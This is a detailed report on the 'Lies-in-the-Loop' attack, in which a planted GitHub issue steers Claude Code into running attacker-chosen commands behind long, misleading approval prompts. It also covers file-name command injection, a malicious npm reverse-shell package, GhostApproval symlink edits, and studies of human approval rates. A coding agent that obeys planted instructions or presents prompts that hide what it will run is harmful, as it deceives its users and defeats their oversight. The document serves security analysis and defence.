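# The Lies-in-the-Loop attack on Claude Code's approval prompts (Checkmarx, 2025)

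## How Claude Code asks for permission and how outside text reaches the prompt

In August 2025, researchers at the security company Checkmarx showed that text planted in a GitHub issue (a bug report on the code-hosting site) could influence the message in which Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks its user for permission. As a result, developers approved a command they had not noticed. Checkmarx named the attack Lies-in-the-Loop and first described it in *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop* in September 2025, followed by *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging* in December. Anthropic declined to treat it as a vulnerability because the command ran only after the user had approved it. Checkmarx argued that users can respond only to what the prompt shows them.

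### From a request to a running command

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs* describe Claude Code in nearly those words. It works in a terminal, the text window where developers type commands, and in code editors such as Microsoft's VS Code. Cursor, Devin and Codex are rival products of the same kind. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* notes that such tools also install packages, run tests, use the network and upload changes to shared projects. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for software developers.)

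The language model can only produce text, so Claude Code runs commands for it. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to put the current folder under version control, which means keeping a record of changes to its files. Claude Code sends the request to the model, along with a description of the tools the model may call. One is Bash, named after a common shell, a program that runs typed commands. The model returns a call to Bash containing the command `git init`. Before anything changes on the computer, Claude Code shows the command to the developer and waits for approval. If the developer accepts, Claude Code passes the command to the shell, which sets up the record. The output goes back to the model, which either writes another command or reports that the job is done.

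Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a page for developers who build their own agents on Claude, describes the same division of labor. Claude writes the command, the developer's program runs it and returns the output, and the session keeps its state for the next command. A real task repeats these steps many times. The approval prompt, which Checkmarx calls a human-in-the-loop (HITL) dialog, appears after the model writes a command and before the program runs it. The prompt matters because an approved command runs with the developer's own rights on the machine, so it can open, delete or send whatever the developer can.

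### Which actions needed a yes

Claude Code asked for permission before only some actions. As of May 2025, Anthropic's documentation, *Manage permissions and security*, sorted the agent's actions into tiers.

| Kind of action | Examples | Approval needed | How long "Yes, don't ask again" lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Opening, listing and searching files | No | Not applicable |
| Shell commands | Anything run through the Bash tool | Yes | Permanently, for that command in that project folder |
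| Changing files | Editing or creating a file | Yes | Until the session ended |

Fetching a web page also needed approval. Under these tiers, Claude Code could read local files without asking, but it needed consent to act on the computer or access the network.

Claude Code was slightly less strict in practice than the table suggests. Pete Freitag, in *Claude Code Permissions*, tested two versions from 2025 and found that the default mode asked before most shell commands but let a few read-only ones through. He also found that forbidding Claude Code to read a file, such as one that holds passwords, blocks only the file-reading tool and a few related ones. The model can still use a shell command to print the same file. In the default mode, the approval prompt for that command is then the remaining protection for the passwords.

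Anthropic's later documentation calls this arrangement Manual mode. It was the default in August 2025, so a developer who had changed no settings saw a prompt for nearly every command that could alter anything. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, terminal and VS Code sessions in current versions start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user.

### What the model writes and what the program draws

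In 2025, the prompt for a shell command showed the command and a one-line summary of its purpose in plain English, inside a thin border. The question of whether to proceed appeared below, with options to accept or tell Claude to do something else.

The model writes both the command and the summary in the tool call. Anthropic lists the command among the input fields that Claude sets. Claude Code's instructions ask the model to describe simple commands in five to ten words and obscure ones at greater length. Checkmarx said it did not know how Claude Code produced the summary, but it found that an attacker's text could alter the summary too.

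Ordinary program code draws the border and presents the choice, and nothing the model writes is supposed to change either. The user can therefore expect the question to appear before the command runs, and the text inside the border to be the command that will run. This doesn't guarantee that the command is what the user asked for or that the summary describes it fairly.

The program's part also does not keep the command short or readable. A shell command can run to several pages. It can chain several commands together with `&&`, so that a harmless first half is followed by something else. It can also contain comments, which are text for human readers that the shell ignores. The command field can therefore hold paragraphs of reassuring English and still contain a valid command. In a terminal, these paragraphs appear in much the same plain characters as everything else on the screen, and Checkmarx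 observed that only a one-pixel border separated the dialog's contents from the surrounding text.

Anthropic's security documentation from October 2025 lists Claude Code's plain-English summaries as a safeguard that helps users understand complex commands. The summaries do help when a command is merely hard to read, but they are much less useful once somebody else has influenced the model, because the same model writes both the command and the summary the user checks it against.

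### How a stranger's text gets into the prompt

An outsider can influence the model without breaking into anything. A language model receives one long run of text that includes the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request, the files it has opened and the output of the last command. People keep track of where such material came from and would not follow instructions just because a document contained them, but models do this unreliably. According to a Google paper on agent security, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, current models do not rigorously separate a user's instructions from untrustworthy outside material. The paper adds that working in a loop increases the risk, because each round gives malicious data another chance to take over the plan.

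Attacks that use this weakness are called prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In direct injection, the user's own input changes the model's behavior. In indirect injection, the text comes from an external source, such as a website or a file, and the user is typically the victim. The attacker may never have had contact with the user and only needs to leave text where the user's agent will read it.

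A bug report is a convenient place to plant instructions for a coding agent, because public GitHub projects usually let outsiders open issues so that developers can learn what is broken. An attacker could describe a plausible fault and then add a paragraph telling coding agents that project policy requires them to run a certain command before any repair. OWASP's first example is almost the same. A developer tells the agent to "fix issue #123", and the agent reads the issue and follows the instructions hidden in it.

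The attacker doesn't have to do anything after that. When the agent fetches the issue, the attacker's paragraph enters the model's context alongside the developer's request. If the model treats the paragraph as part of the task, it writes the command requested there. Claude Code displays that command like any other, inside the border with a summary and a question. The developer sees a request that appears to come from Claude about the task they just set, and the approval prompt doesn't show that the wording originated with someone else.

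Outside text can reach the prompt through ordinary use of Claude Code. Anthropic's own guide to good practice recommended a shortcut, `/github-issue`, which has the agent read an issue, look for the cause and offer a fix. Checkmarx built its demonstration on that shortcut because it could assume that many people used it. Issues on public projects are clearly untrusted content, so the recommendation is in tension with Anthropic's security documentation from the same year, which told users to avoid piping untrusted content directly to Claude.

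Besides issues, OWASP's cheat sheet names comments on proposed code changes, README files, release notes, error messages and web pages as channels for outside text. Some of these can carry text that the model reads but a person viewing the page can't see. OWASP writes that all such material becomes instructions when the agent reads it. That is a safe assumption for defenders, but it overstates what happens, because models often ignore planted instructions. Checkmarx itself cautioned that its results varied from one run to the next. Attackers can tolerate these failures because a public issue is free to post and every developer who points an agent at it gives the attack another try.

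### Why so much rested on the user's answer

The approval prompt does more than catch honest mistakes, because models cannot reliably ignore planted instructions. According to OWASP's page on prompt injection, it is unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists, given how the models work. OWASP therefore recommends seven measures to limit the damage, including having a human approve high-risk actions. The page is part of OWASP's list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. Prompt injection kept first place in the August 2026 edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

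OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, another entry on the list, gives the same advice. It covers systems that can do harm when a model's output goes wrong for any reason, and traces the danger to excessive functions, permissions and autonomy. Its example is an assistant that summarizes a person's email until a malicious message tells it to search the inbox and forward what it finds. The assistant's maker could choose a mail tool that cannot send, give the assistant read-only access to the account, or require the user to press "send" on every draft.

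The first two remedies work well for an email summarizer, which never needed to send anything, but they fit a coding agent badly. OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended tools, such as one that runs shell commands, and to prefer narrow ones, such as one that can only write a file. But a coding agent is useful mostly because it can run tests, install packages and start programs, and a separate narrow tool for each of those jobs would never cover what developers ask for. Tightening permissions is also difficult, since the agent needs access to the code it is supposed to repair. User approval doesn't limit what the agent can do, and takes only some of the user's time. Checkmarx concluded that approval is particularly important for code assistants, which "often lack other safeguards" because they must be able to run commands.

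Google also relied on user approval for its assistant Gemini. *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists user confirmation as one of five layers of defense, together with filters that look for malicious instructions and a check that removes suspicious links. In its example, a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini shows the three events it has found and waits for confirmation. Elsewhere, in a sentence that Checkmarx quotes, Google called the human in the loop "a final safeguard against unauthorized or unintended actions" after an injection has succeeded. Almost anyone can check a list of three events at a glance, but a shell command can be anything, and checking one properly takes knowledge of the shell and the patience to read to the end.

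Checkmarx's remark about missing safeguards is a little too strong for Claude Code. The May 2025 documentation mentions an analysis of the full request for harmful instructions, and a blocklist that stopped `curl` and `wget`, two common commands for downloading files from the web. By October, Anthropic also listed a check that sent suspicious commands back to the user even if the user had approved them before, and a separate context for fetched web pages, which kept their text from mixing directly with the rest of the session. Some of these measures still rely on the user's judgment, because a suspicious command produces another prompt. The October list also included a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. These limits don't depend on how carefully the user reads a prompt, but users had to turn the sandbox on themselves.

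## What Checkmarx demonstrated

Two Checkmarx researchers, Ori Ron and Dor Tumarkin, came to study the approval prompt while trying to trick Claude Code's security review, a command Anthropic had recently added that has the agent look through a project for flaws. *Bypassing Claude Code* reports that during a review, Claude Code may write a small test to find out what a piece of code does and ask to run it. In one trial, the researchers gave it a function with a meaningless name, and the test sent a live query to a database. In another, they split a payload, the part of an attack that does the harm, across several files. Claude Code treated the fragments as suspicious, wrote a test that joined them together and ran the result after the user confirmed. Some developers who already used Claude Code were surprised to learn that a security review could execute the code it was reviewing.

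The researchers then narrowed their goal to making Claude Code run a command that an outsider had chosen. They used the Windows calculator as the payload because it is harmless and opens visibly. An attacker who can start the calculator can start any other program the user has permission to run.

### A second command inside a file name

The first method involved no deception. The researchers had Claude Code check every file in a folder with Git, the version-control program, which is a common request. Claude Code writes each file's name into the command that checks it. The researchers added a file whose name consisted of the symbols that join two shell commands, followed by the name of the calculator program. Claude Code didn't put the name in quotation marks, so the shell ran it as a second command and opened the calculator.

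Security specialists call this command injection, a problem much older than language models. The usual fix is to pass the file name separately from the command, so that the shell never interprets it. In Checkmarx's scenario, an attacker adds such a file to a shared project and waits for someone to run a security review there. The victim must have told Claude Code to trust the folder, but the review requires that anyway.

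The approval prompt for this command clearly showed the call to the calculator. Checkmarx reported the problem on August 27, 2025, but Anthropic rejected the report because the user could read the command and refuse it. The researchers therefore tried to change what the user could read.

### An issue that pushed the command off the screen

Checkmarx's researchers moved their instructions into a GitHub issue, where they could address the model directly, and used the `/github-issue` shortcut to get Claude Code to read it. The shortcut may be less widely used than Checkmarx assumed, since Anthropic's guide, *Claude Code*, offers it as an example of what developers can write for themselves, and it works only after a developer has saved its text in the project. That text lists eight steps, from fetching the issue and searching the code to running tests, uploading the fix and proposing it to the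 project, but none of them is to check who wrote the issue.

Checkmarx's issue looked like a notice about new security rules for development teams. It set out a compulsory format for status checks that joined the calculator to the Git command and added a very long stretch of harmless text after it. Instructions in the issue explicitly required Claude Code to run the command, so the file with the odd name was no longer necessary. The researchers left these instructions easy to read for the demonstration, though a real attacker could have disguised them.

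Little looked unusual to the developer. The developer used the shortcut to ask for a fix, Claude Code fetched the issue and confirmed that it would help, and moments later an approval prompt appeared. Because a terminal keeps the newest lines in view, the developer saw the end of the prompt, where the last part of the planted text resembled routine output from a status check and was followed by the usual question about whether to proceed. Pressing Enter ran the line that started the calculator, which was at the top of the prompt, well above the edge of the window.

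When the researchers made the window taller, the real command came into view. Claude Code had displayed it all along, inside its own border and above a genuine question. The planted text was so long that it left no room on the screen for the command, but it hadn't replaced anything. Checkmarx later called the technique "forging", which can suggest a counterfeit prompt that shows one command and runs another, but no stage of the Claude Code demonstration involved such a prompt.

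Checkmarx asked whether a developer in a hurry would have caught the line at the top. Such a developer might work like the engineers described in Anthropic's guide, who keep three or four copies of a project in separate terminal tabs, start Claude Code in each, and cycle through the tabs to approve or deny requests. Someone who works this way will often see a prompt while thinking about a different task.

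### A false warning with an offer to fix it

Checkmarx expected readers to point out that a user can easily scroll up. Its next version made the harmless text longer, and the text now reported an invented critical flaw, a command injection, in the developer's own project. It named a file and a line number, rated the severity, explained how an attacker could exploit the flaw, and recommended a repair.

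The format was a good choice because a developer who had used Claude Code's security review would have seen real reports that looked like this one. A genuine finding that Checkmarx reproduced in *Bypassing Claude Code* has the same parts in the same order: severity, category, description, exploit scenario and recommendation.

Claude Code's question about whether to proceed came directly below the recommendation, so it read as an offer to apply the fix. Saying yes actually approved the command far above, which still started the calculator. Checkmarx found this command hard to spot even when scrolling up to look for it. The planted text in the earlier version mostly took up room, but the false report also gave the developer a reason to say yes and explained why the prompt was so long. Checkmarx compared the added urgency to phishing, in which a fake message hurries its reader into a mistake.

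### A malicious package in place of the calculator

So far the researchers had run nothing dangerous. Checkmarx used its last test to address the objection that a model might open a calculator but still refuse a plainly hostile command, such as one that uses netcat. Netcat is a small program that opens network connections and can also give someone else control of a computer.

The researchers built a package for npm, which JavaScript developers use to install one another's code, and put it in a GitHub repository under a different account. An npm package can include a script that runs during installation. The script in this package used netcat to open a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. The researchers then asked Claude Code to install the package, again with a carefully written message attached.

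The test opened a calculator but not a reverse shell. Checkmarx took this to mean that the netcat command had failed because the test machine didn't have netcat installed, and wrote that a user who did have it would have been in trouble. That is probably right, but the test showed only that the package's script ran; nobody gained control of the machine.

The test also doesn't quite resolve the objection about hostile commands, since the netcat command was already in the package and Claude Code never had to write it. For the user, though, this version may be the most worrying of the four. In the calculator versions, a patient reader could find the harmful command in the prompt. Here the user was asked to approve installing a package, which coding agents do all the time, and the reverse shell was in a script inside that package. A user who scrolled to the top would have seen the install command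 but not the script it would run.

### What the December post added

In December 2025 Checkmarx described further ways to shape an approval prompt. The September versions put harmless text after the dangerous command, so a user who scrolled to the top would see the command. An attacker can also put harmless text before the command, so that both the top and the bottom of the prompt look harmless and the user has to read everything in between to find it.

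A tampered one-line description then removes the easiest check, because a developer who doesn't want to read a long command may well rely on that line instead. These additions make the real command harder to find but leave it in the prompt. Checkmarx did not report testing them on developers.

Checkmarx also found a flaw in Copilot Chat, Microsoft's assistant for the VS Code editor, that points toward a stronger attack. Copilot Chat formats its messages with Markdown, a notation in which a few typed symbols produce headings, links or boxes of code. It did not properly neutralize these symbols in outside text before displaying it, so the text could change the layout of the message.

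An attacker could in theory use this weakness to show the user a harmless command instead of the one awaiting approval. Approval prompts usually show the command in a code box. The attacker could plant symbols that close the box early, add a long explanation that pushes the real command out of view, and then plant more symbols that open a new box containing the harmless command.

When Copilot Chat's prompt first appeared, everything was inside the code box as plain text, and the command was clear. The Markdown formatting took effect only after the user had approved or skipped the command, too late to influence the answer. For the demonstration, the researchers typed the Markdown in themselves instead of planting it in outside material. Checkmarx concluded that the flaw added no risk to this particular prompt. It guessed that an agent where the formatting takes effect before the user answers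 "either already exists or will in the future", but it did not name one.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* reported that injected content can in some cases replace dangerous commands with innocuous ones, but Checkmarx had described this only as a possibility.

### How much the tests establish

Checkmarx claimed in its September post that the attack worked on every developer who took part, all of whom had consented to the test. It did not publish how many there were, how experienced they were, how it chose them or what they knew beforehand.

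The missing number of participants makes a large difference. If n people take a test and all of them approve, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the true approval rate is the nth root of 0.05. That is about 55% for five developers and 86% for twenty, so unanimous approval could reflect quite different levels of danger. Consent also makes the result harder to interpret, because people who know they are in a test may read more carefully than usual, or may approve more readily since nothing of theirs is at stake.

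Checkmarx also had no control group, so it is unclear how much the long text contributed to the approvals. Some developers might have approved the calculator even in a short prompt that showed it openly, out of habit or because they trusted the agent. The file-name method could have served as a comparison because its prompt did show the calculator openly, but Checkmarx reported no trials of that method on developers.

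The attack also depends on Claude Code following the planted instructions before the user is asked to approve anything, and Checkmarx gave no success rate for that step. It said only that results varied and that the attack works "surprisingly often". Checkmarx also didn't name the version of Claude Code or the model behind it, so the result is hard to repeat or compare with later versions.

Press coverage added no figures. Security Boulevard's *Checkmarx Surfaces Lies-in-the-Middle Attack to Compromise AI Tools* (2025) cites Darren Meyer, a research advocate at Checkmarx, as saying that no tested developer discovered the attack. Meyer had edited the September post, so this is the same team repeating its claim. Even so, the recordings and screenshots show that a stranger's issue could produce such a prompt and how a competent developer would miss the command. The tests do not show how often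 that happens.

A third Checkmarx text, the October marketing post *When the AI Lies* (2025), uses the same name for something else. It describes a package that turns harmful depending on its internal state, and Claude Code learning from the developer's feedback to approve the same pattern again. Neither research post mentions such learning, and the attack they document doesn't need it, so the October post is a poor guide to how that attack works.

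### Use by criminals

When Checkmarx first published the attack, Security Boulevard wrote that it was unclear how much criminals were already using it. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an attacker using a forged approval prompt against a real victim. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a victim would have approved the command in the normal way and may never connect it with a later theft.

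Attackers have planted instructions for coding agents by other means, and the case closest to Checkmarx's involved Cline, a company that makes a coding agent. According to the AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI, an unknown attacker reportedly used prompt injection against the system that sorted Cline's GitHub issues, and combined it with a second weakness to obtain publishing credentials. On February 17, 2026, someone used a still-valid credential to release an unauthorized version of Cline's software, which installed another program, OpenClaw, that users had not intended to install. Cline said OpenClaw was not malicious, withdrew support for the release the same day and said it had found no evidence that user data had been exposed.

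The attack on Cline also began with text in a GitHub issue that Claude Code would read, as in Checkmarx's demonstration. But the attacker did not need to disguise an approval prompt, because nobody was there to approve commands. Cline had set up Claude Code to start whenever anyone opened an issue and had allowed it in advance to run shell commands (Willison, 2026). In October 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) described an instruction file planted on a real customer's computer that told a coding agent to install known malware. A security company said it had blocked the attack before any code ran.

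## How Anthropic and Microsoft responded

Checkmarx reported its findings to Anthropic and Microsoft before publishing them, and neither company accepted them as a vulnerability. Anthropic received the report about the file-name method on August 27, 2025, and the report about the misleading approval prompt a day later. It acknowledged both and closed them as Informative, the status for reports that a company has read but does not accept as vulnerabilities. Microsoft received the report about Copilot Chat on October 15 and acknowledged it the same day. On October 28 it told Checkmarx its engineers were still working on the issue, and on November 4 it marked the case as completed without a fix.

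### Anthropic's reasoning

Anthropic first replied through an automated account, rejecting the report because Claude Code had displayed an explicit prompt that let the user refuse the command. Anthropic added that it would be very interested in a way to run code without such a prompt.

An Anthropic employee answered the second report after watching the researchers' video. The employee first checked that the user still had to select "Yes" for the command, which the reply spelled out in full, including the calculator. If so, the employee wrote, the user had given explicit permission, and the attack fell outside Anthropic's threat model, its statement of which attacks Claude Code should withstand. The reply, which Checkmarx published, said users were responsible for reviewing every prompt carefully, "including scrolling up to see the entire prompt". Anthropic again asked for reports of anything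 that ran automatically without consent.

Anthropic's current documentation page, *How we approach security*, contains the same rule that users are responsible for checking that proposed code and commands are safe before they approve them. The page also advises users to verify changes to critical files and to run scripts in virtual machines, especially when the work involves outside web services.

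There is a practical case for drawing the line at consent. Users can approve destructive commands with no attacker involved, and if every harmful command they approved counted as a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic could hardly offer a shell at all. A recording can also fairly easily show whether a prompt appeared and the user accepted it, but whether the prompt was clear enough is a matter of judgment.

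### Flaws that Anthropic did accept

Anthropic did patch a flaw that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. When a developer starts Claude Code in a new folder, a dialog asks whether they trust the files there. According to *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, an attacker could trick versions before 1.0.111 into running a project's code before the user accepted that dialog. The developer only had to start Claude Code in a hostile folder. GitHub rated the flaw's severity at 8.7 out of 10.

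Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates version 1.0.111 to September 10, 2025, two weeks after the Checkmarx reports. The advisory followed on October 3 and credits an outside researcher with reporting the problem, according to the text reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025). Like that problem, the file-name method began with a hostile project and ended with an attacker's command running on the developer's computer. Anthropic treated the cases differently because in one of them the user had answered a prompt first.

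Anthropic applied the same rule to another flaw, which could put a user into a permissive mode without showing the trust dialog. The advisory was published in March 2026 and is reproduced as *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software. According to the advisory, a hostile project could run tools "without explicit user consent".

Another advisory, dated September 3, 2025 in GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), fits the rule less well. It came six days after Checkmarx reported the misleading prompt. Claude Code's trust dialog had asked, "Do you trust the files in this folder?" but had not properly explained that choosing "Yes, proceed" would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without further confirmation. Anthropic accepted that this might not have been clear to users and reworded the warning.

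In that case the user had approved a prompt, yet Anthropic still published an advisory about arbitrary code execution. This implies that Anthropic did not always consider approval enough, and that the prompt also had to explain what the user was approving. Anthropic could still reject Checkmarx's report under that requirement, because the approval prompt did contain the command. But Anthropic did not mention this requirement in its replies to Checkmarx, which read as though the user's approval of any prompt was enough.

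### Microsoft's reasons

The flaw reported to Microsoft was different, because the planted formatting in Copilot Chat took effect only after the user had answered. In the reply that Checkmarx published, Microsoft based its decision on the grounds that the behavior required multiple user actions that were not part of the default setup, that it did not reproduce reliably across environments, and that the product displayed warnings. Microsoft also assumed that people review and trust the code they choose to run, a principle behind the trust setting in its VS Code editor. It still called the report a thoughtful observation and passed it to the engineering team to look for ways to make the behavior more transparent.

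Reliability is a weak general test for attacks on language models, because an attacker can keep trying after many failures. Microsoft's decision was still reasonable for this report. It is little evidence of how Microsoft would handle an approval prompt that misled people before they answered, because Checkmarx had not shown Microsoft one.

### Checkmarx's answer

Checkmarx replied that a person can respond only to what the agent shows them. The person sees only the agent's description of the action, which the attacker helped to write.

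Checkmarx conceded that a careful target can in theory detect the attack, as with phishing. Companies train staff to expect phishing and buy tools to filter it. But Checkmarx wrote that few users knew about misleading approval prompts and that organizations had no reasonable tools for preventing them. Advice to be careful was therefore harder for users to follow with approval prompts than with email.

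The researchers understood Anthropic's point of view, which they summed up as "buyer beware". They thanked the company for responding promptly, professionally and reasonably, and found its explanations of what it counted as a vulnerability consistent and clear. In December, Checkmarx accepted that approval prompts naturally place some responsibility on the user, but argued that agent developers could do more to help users recognize a suspicious prompt.

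### Unreadable prompts and incomplete prompts

Checkmarx's argument covers both approval prompts that are accurate but so long that few people will find the important line, and prompts that leave out the important fact.

The calculator demonstrations had the first problem. The command was in the prompt, so users could have responded to it by scrolling up, as Anthropic told them to. The complaint is about how much reading a vendor can expect, particularly from someone who answers many such prompts a day. Each user can only try to read more carefully, but Anthropic controls the prompt's layout and can make it easier for everyone to read.

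Anthropic's advice to read the whole prompt would not have helped against the malicious npm package, because the package's harmful script never appeared in the prompt. This is partly an old risk of installing other people's software, since a developer who installs a package by hand doesn't see its script either.

*GhostApproval*, a report that the security company Wiz published in July 2026, has a clearer example of an incomplete prompt. Wiz planted a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another file, so that an edit to what looked like a project settings file changed a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. Claude Code displayed the prompt "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" Even a user who read the whole prompt would not learn which file the edit would change. One possible target was the list of keys that allow people to log in to the computer remotely, so approving the edit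 could give an attacker lasting access.

In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the model's written reasoning identified the supposed settings file as a configuration file for zsh, a common shell, but the approval prompt did not include this. Wiz argued that informed consent requires accurate information, and called consent without it "formally present but substantively empty".

Wiz found variations of the flaw in six coding agents. The vendors' responses up to publication on July 8 differed:

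| Coding agent | What the user saw | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A prompt before the edit, naming only the link | Anthropic rejected the report on February 15 |
| Cursor | A preview before the edit, naming only the link | Cursor released a fix on June 5 |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt before the edit, naming only the link | Google released a fix on May 22 |
| Amazon Q Developer | An "Undo" option after the edit | Amazon released a fix on May 27 |
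| Windsurf | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons after the edit | Its maker acknowledged the report but gave no further update |
| Augment | No prompt at all | Augment acknowledged the report but gave no further update |

Wiz wrote that most vendors had treated the problem as a vulnerability and fixed it, but by its own count three of the six had done so. Amazon Q, Windsurf and Augment are less comparable to Claude Code because they changed the file without waiting for an answer, which would also be a vulnerability under Anthropic's rule. Only Cursor and Antigravity asked first but left out the real destination, as Claude Code did, and the makers of both fixed the problem. Two cases are a small sample, but they show that a vendor can accept responsibility for an incomplete prompt even when the user has approved the action.

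Anthropic based its rejection on the user's two confirmations, first that they trusted the folder when they started Claude Code there, and then that they approved the edit. The first is a fair point, since someone who trusts a hostile folder has already exposed themselves to whatever code is in it. But it is a weaker argument for Lies-in-the-Loop, where the planted text came from a stranger's GitHub issue, because developers may have good reason to trust their own project without trusting everyone who can report a bug in it.

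The second act of consent, approving the edit, is harder to defend. Claude Code asks about the edit even after the user has trusted the folder because the user may still want to refuse, and a user can't sensibly decide that without knowing which file will change.

### The warning Anthropic says it had already added

On July 7, the day before Wiz published, Anthropic told Wiz that Claude Code already had a warning about symbolic links. Anthropic said it had shipped the warning in version 2.1.32 on February 5, nine days before Wiz reported the problem, after an internal security review. If so, Anthropic's triage staff dismissed the problem as out of scope after its security reviewers had thought it worth fixing.

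Wiz first found the problem on February 10, five days after the warning had supposedly shipped. It lists Claude Code version 2.1.42, which Anthropic dates to February 13. Yet the prompt Wiz described had no warning. Wiz may have run an older version for that test, or the warning may not have covered its case. Wiz confirms that versions from 2.1.173 on follow the link and warn users before changing a sensitive file.

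The changelog entry for version 2.1.32 does not mention the warning, but that is poor evidence that Anthropic made no change. The entry for version 1.0.111 does not mention the trust-dialog fix either, though the government database confirms that fix.

### Later changes to the prompt

The existing entries show that Anthropic has since changed how Claude Code displays commands and approval prompts. None of the entries described here mentions Checkmarx, so they do not establish that its report prompted the changes. On October 24, 2025, Anthropic introduced a new design for permission prompts, without describing it further. In March 2026 it fixed the prompt for commands that moved to another folder and then ran a second command. The prompt had offered only permission to read the folder, and after the fix it also showed the second command. Anthropic listed this as a bug fix, although the old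 prompt had left out part of what the user was approving.

In April 2026, Anthropic changed how Claude Code displays multi-line commands that begin with a comment. The transcript, Claude Code's record of the session, now showed the full command. Anthropic described this as "closing a UI-spoofing vector", which treats a misleading display as a security problem. But that description refers to the transcript, and does not establish that the approval prompt had the same fault.

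A release from around the end of that month was more relevant to Checkmarx's demonstration. Anthropic let users scroll dialogs that were too tall for the terminal with the arrow keys, page keys or mouse wheel. That makes it easier to follow the advice to scroll up, but users still have to realize that there is something above the edge of the window.

In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to stop offering "don't ask again" when it could not display the content in full, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.235 Major Updates* (2026). Users could no longer give standing permission to a request they could only partly see. The same version made the prompt's wording match the actual scope of the permission.

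In October 2026, Anthropic made two changes that dealt with problems it had earlier placed outside its threat model. According to the October 1 release notes (Anthropic, 2026), Claude Code now names the real destination and waits for a person to decide when a shell command would write through a symbolic link in a project to a sensitive file or a place outside the project. On October 30, Anthropic changed the list of recently blocked actions, where users can still approve an action that was blocked. Claude Code now refuses that approval if the user can't read the whole request, even if only because the terminal window is too short. The October 30 entry does not mention ordinary approval prompts.

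## How well approval protects users, and what could repair or replace it

An approval prompt can fail to protect users because it misleads them or because they don't read it. The prompt in GhostApproval misled even careful readers, while Checkmarx's calculator demonstrations relied on both a misleading layout and a hurried reader. A vendor can fix a misleading prompt by changing what it displays, but that does little for someone who approves everything.

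### How often people refuse

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The figure was 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading the prompts. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they are willing to disagree with it. The comparison is only suggestive, since users can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, which is rarely a reason to refuse a single command.

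Many users also choose to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who didn't. This is discouraging because Checkmarx's first recommendation to users was education, but people who use agents heavily may simply hear of more incidents and also approve more actions.

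### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior was being studied.

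They refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the overlap:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
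| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both auto mode and human review would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. This calculation assumes that people would review prompts as they did in the study, but someone who saw only a few a day might read them more carefully.

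The testers also got worse as sessions went on, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of their failures, because they approved most dangerous commands even near the start.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where none of their own projects were at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The commands were in plain view, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a disguised prompt works, though disguise would probably not make people more likely to refuse. Anthropic also published the results to justify a change to its own product.

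*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players made 409,000 decisions under time pressure. They missed about a third of the threats, even though about 34% of the commands were dangerous and players knew to expect attacks.

### How much a better display helps

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether people make better decisions when the prompt contains more information. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions by an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each person saw one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

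| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

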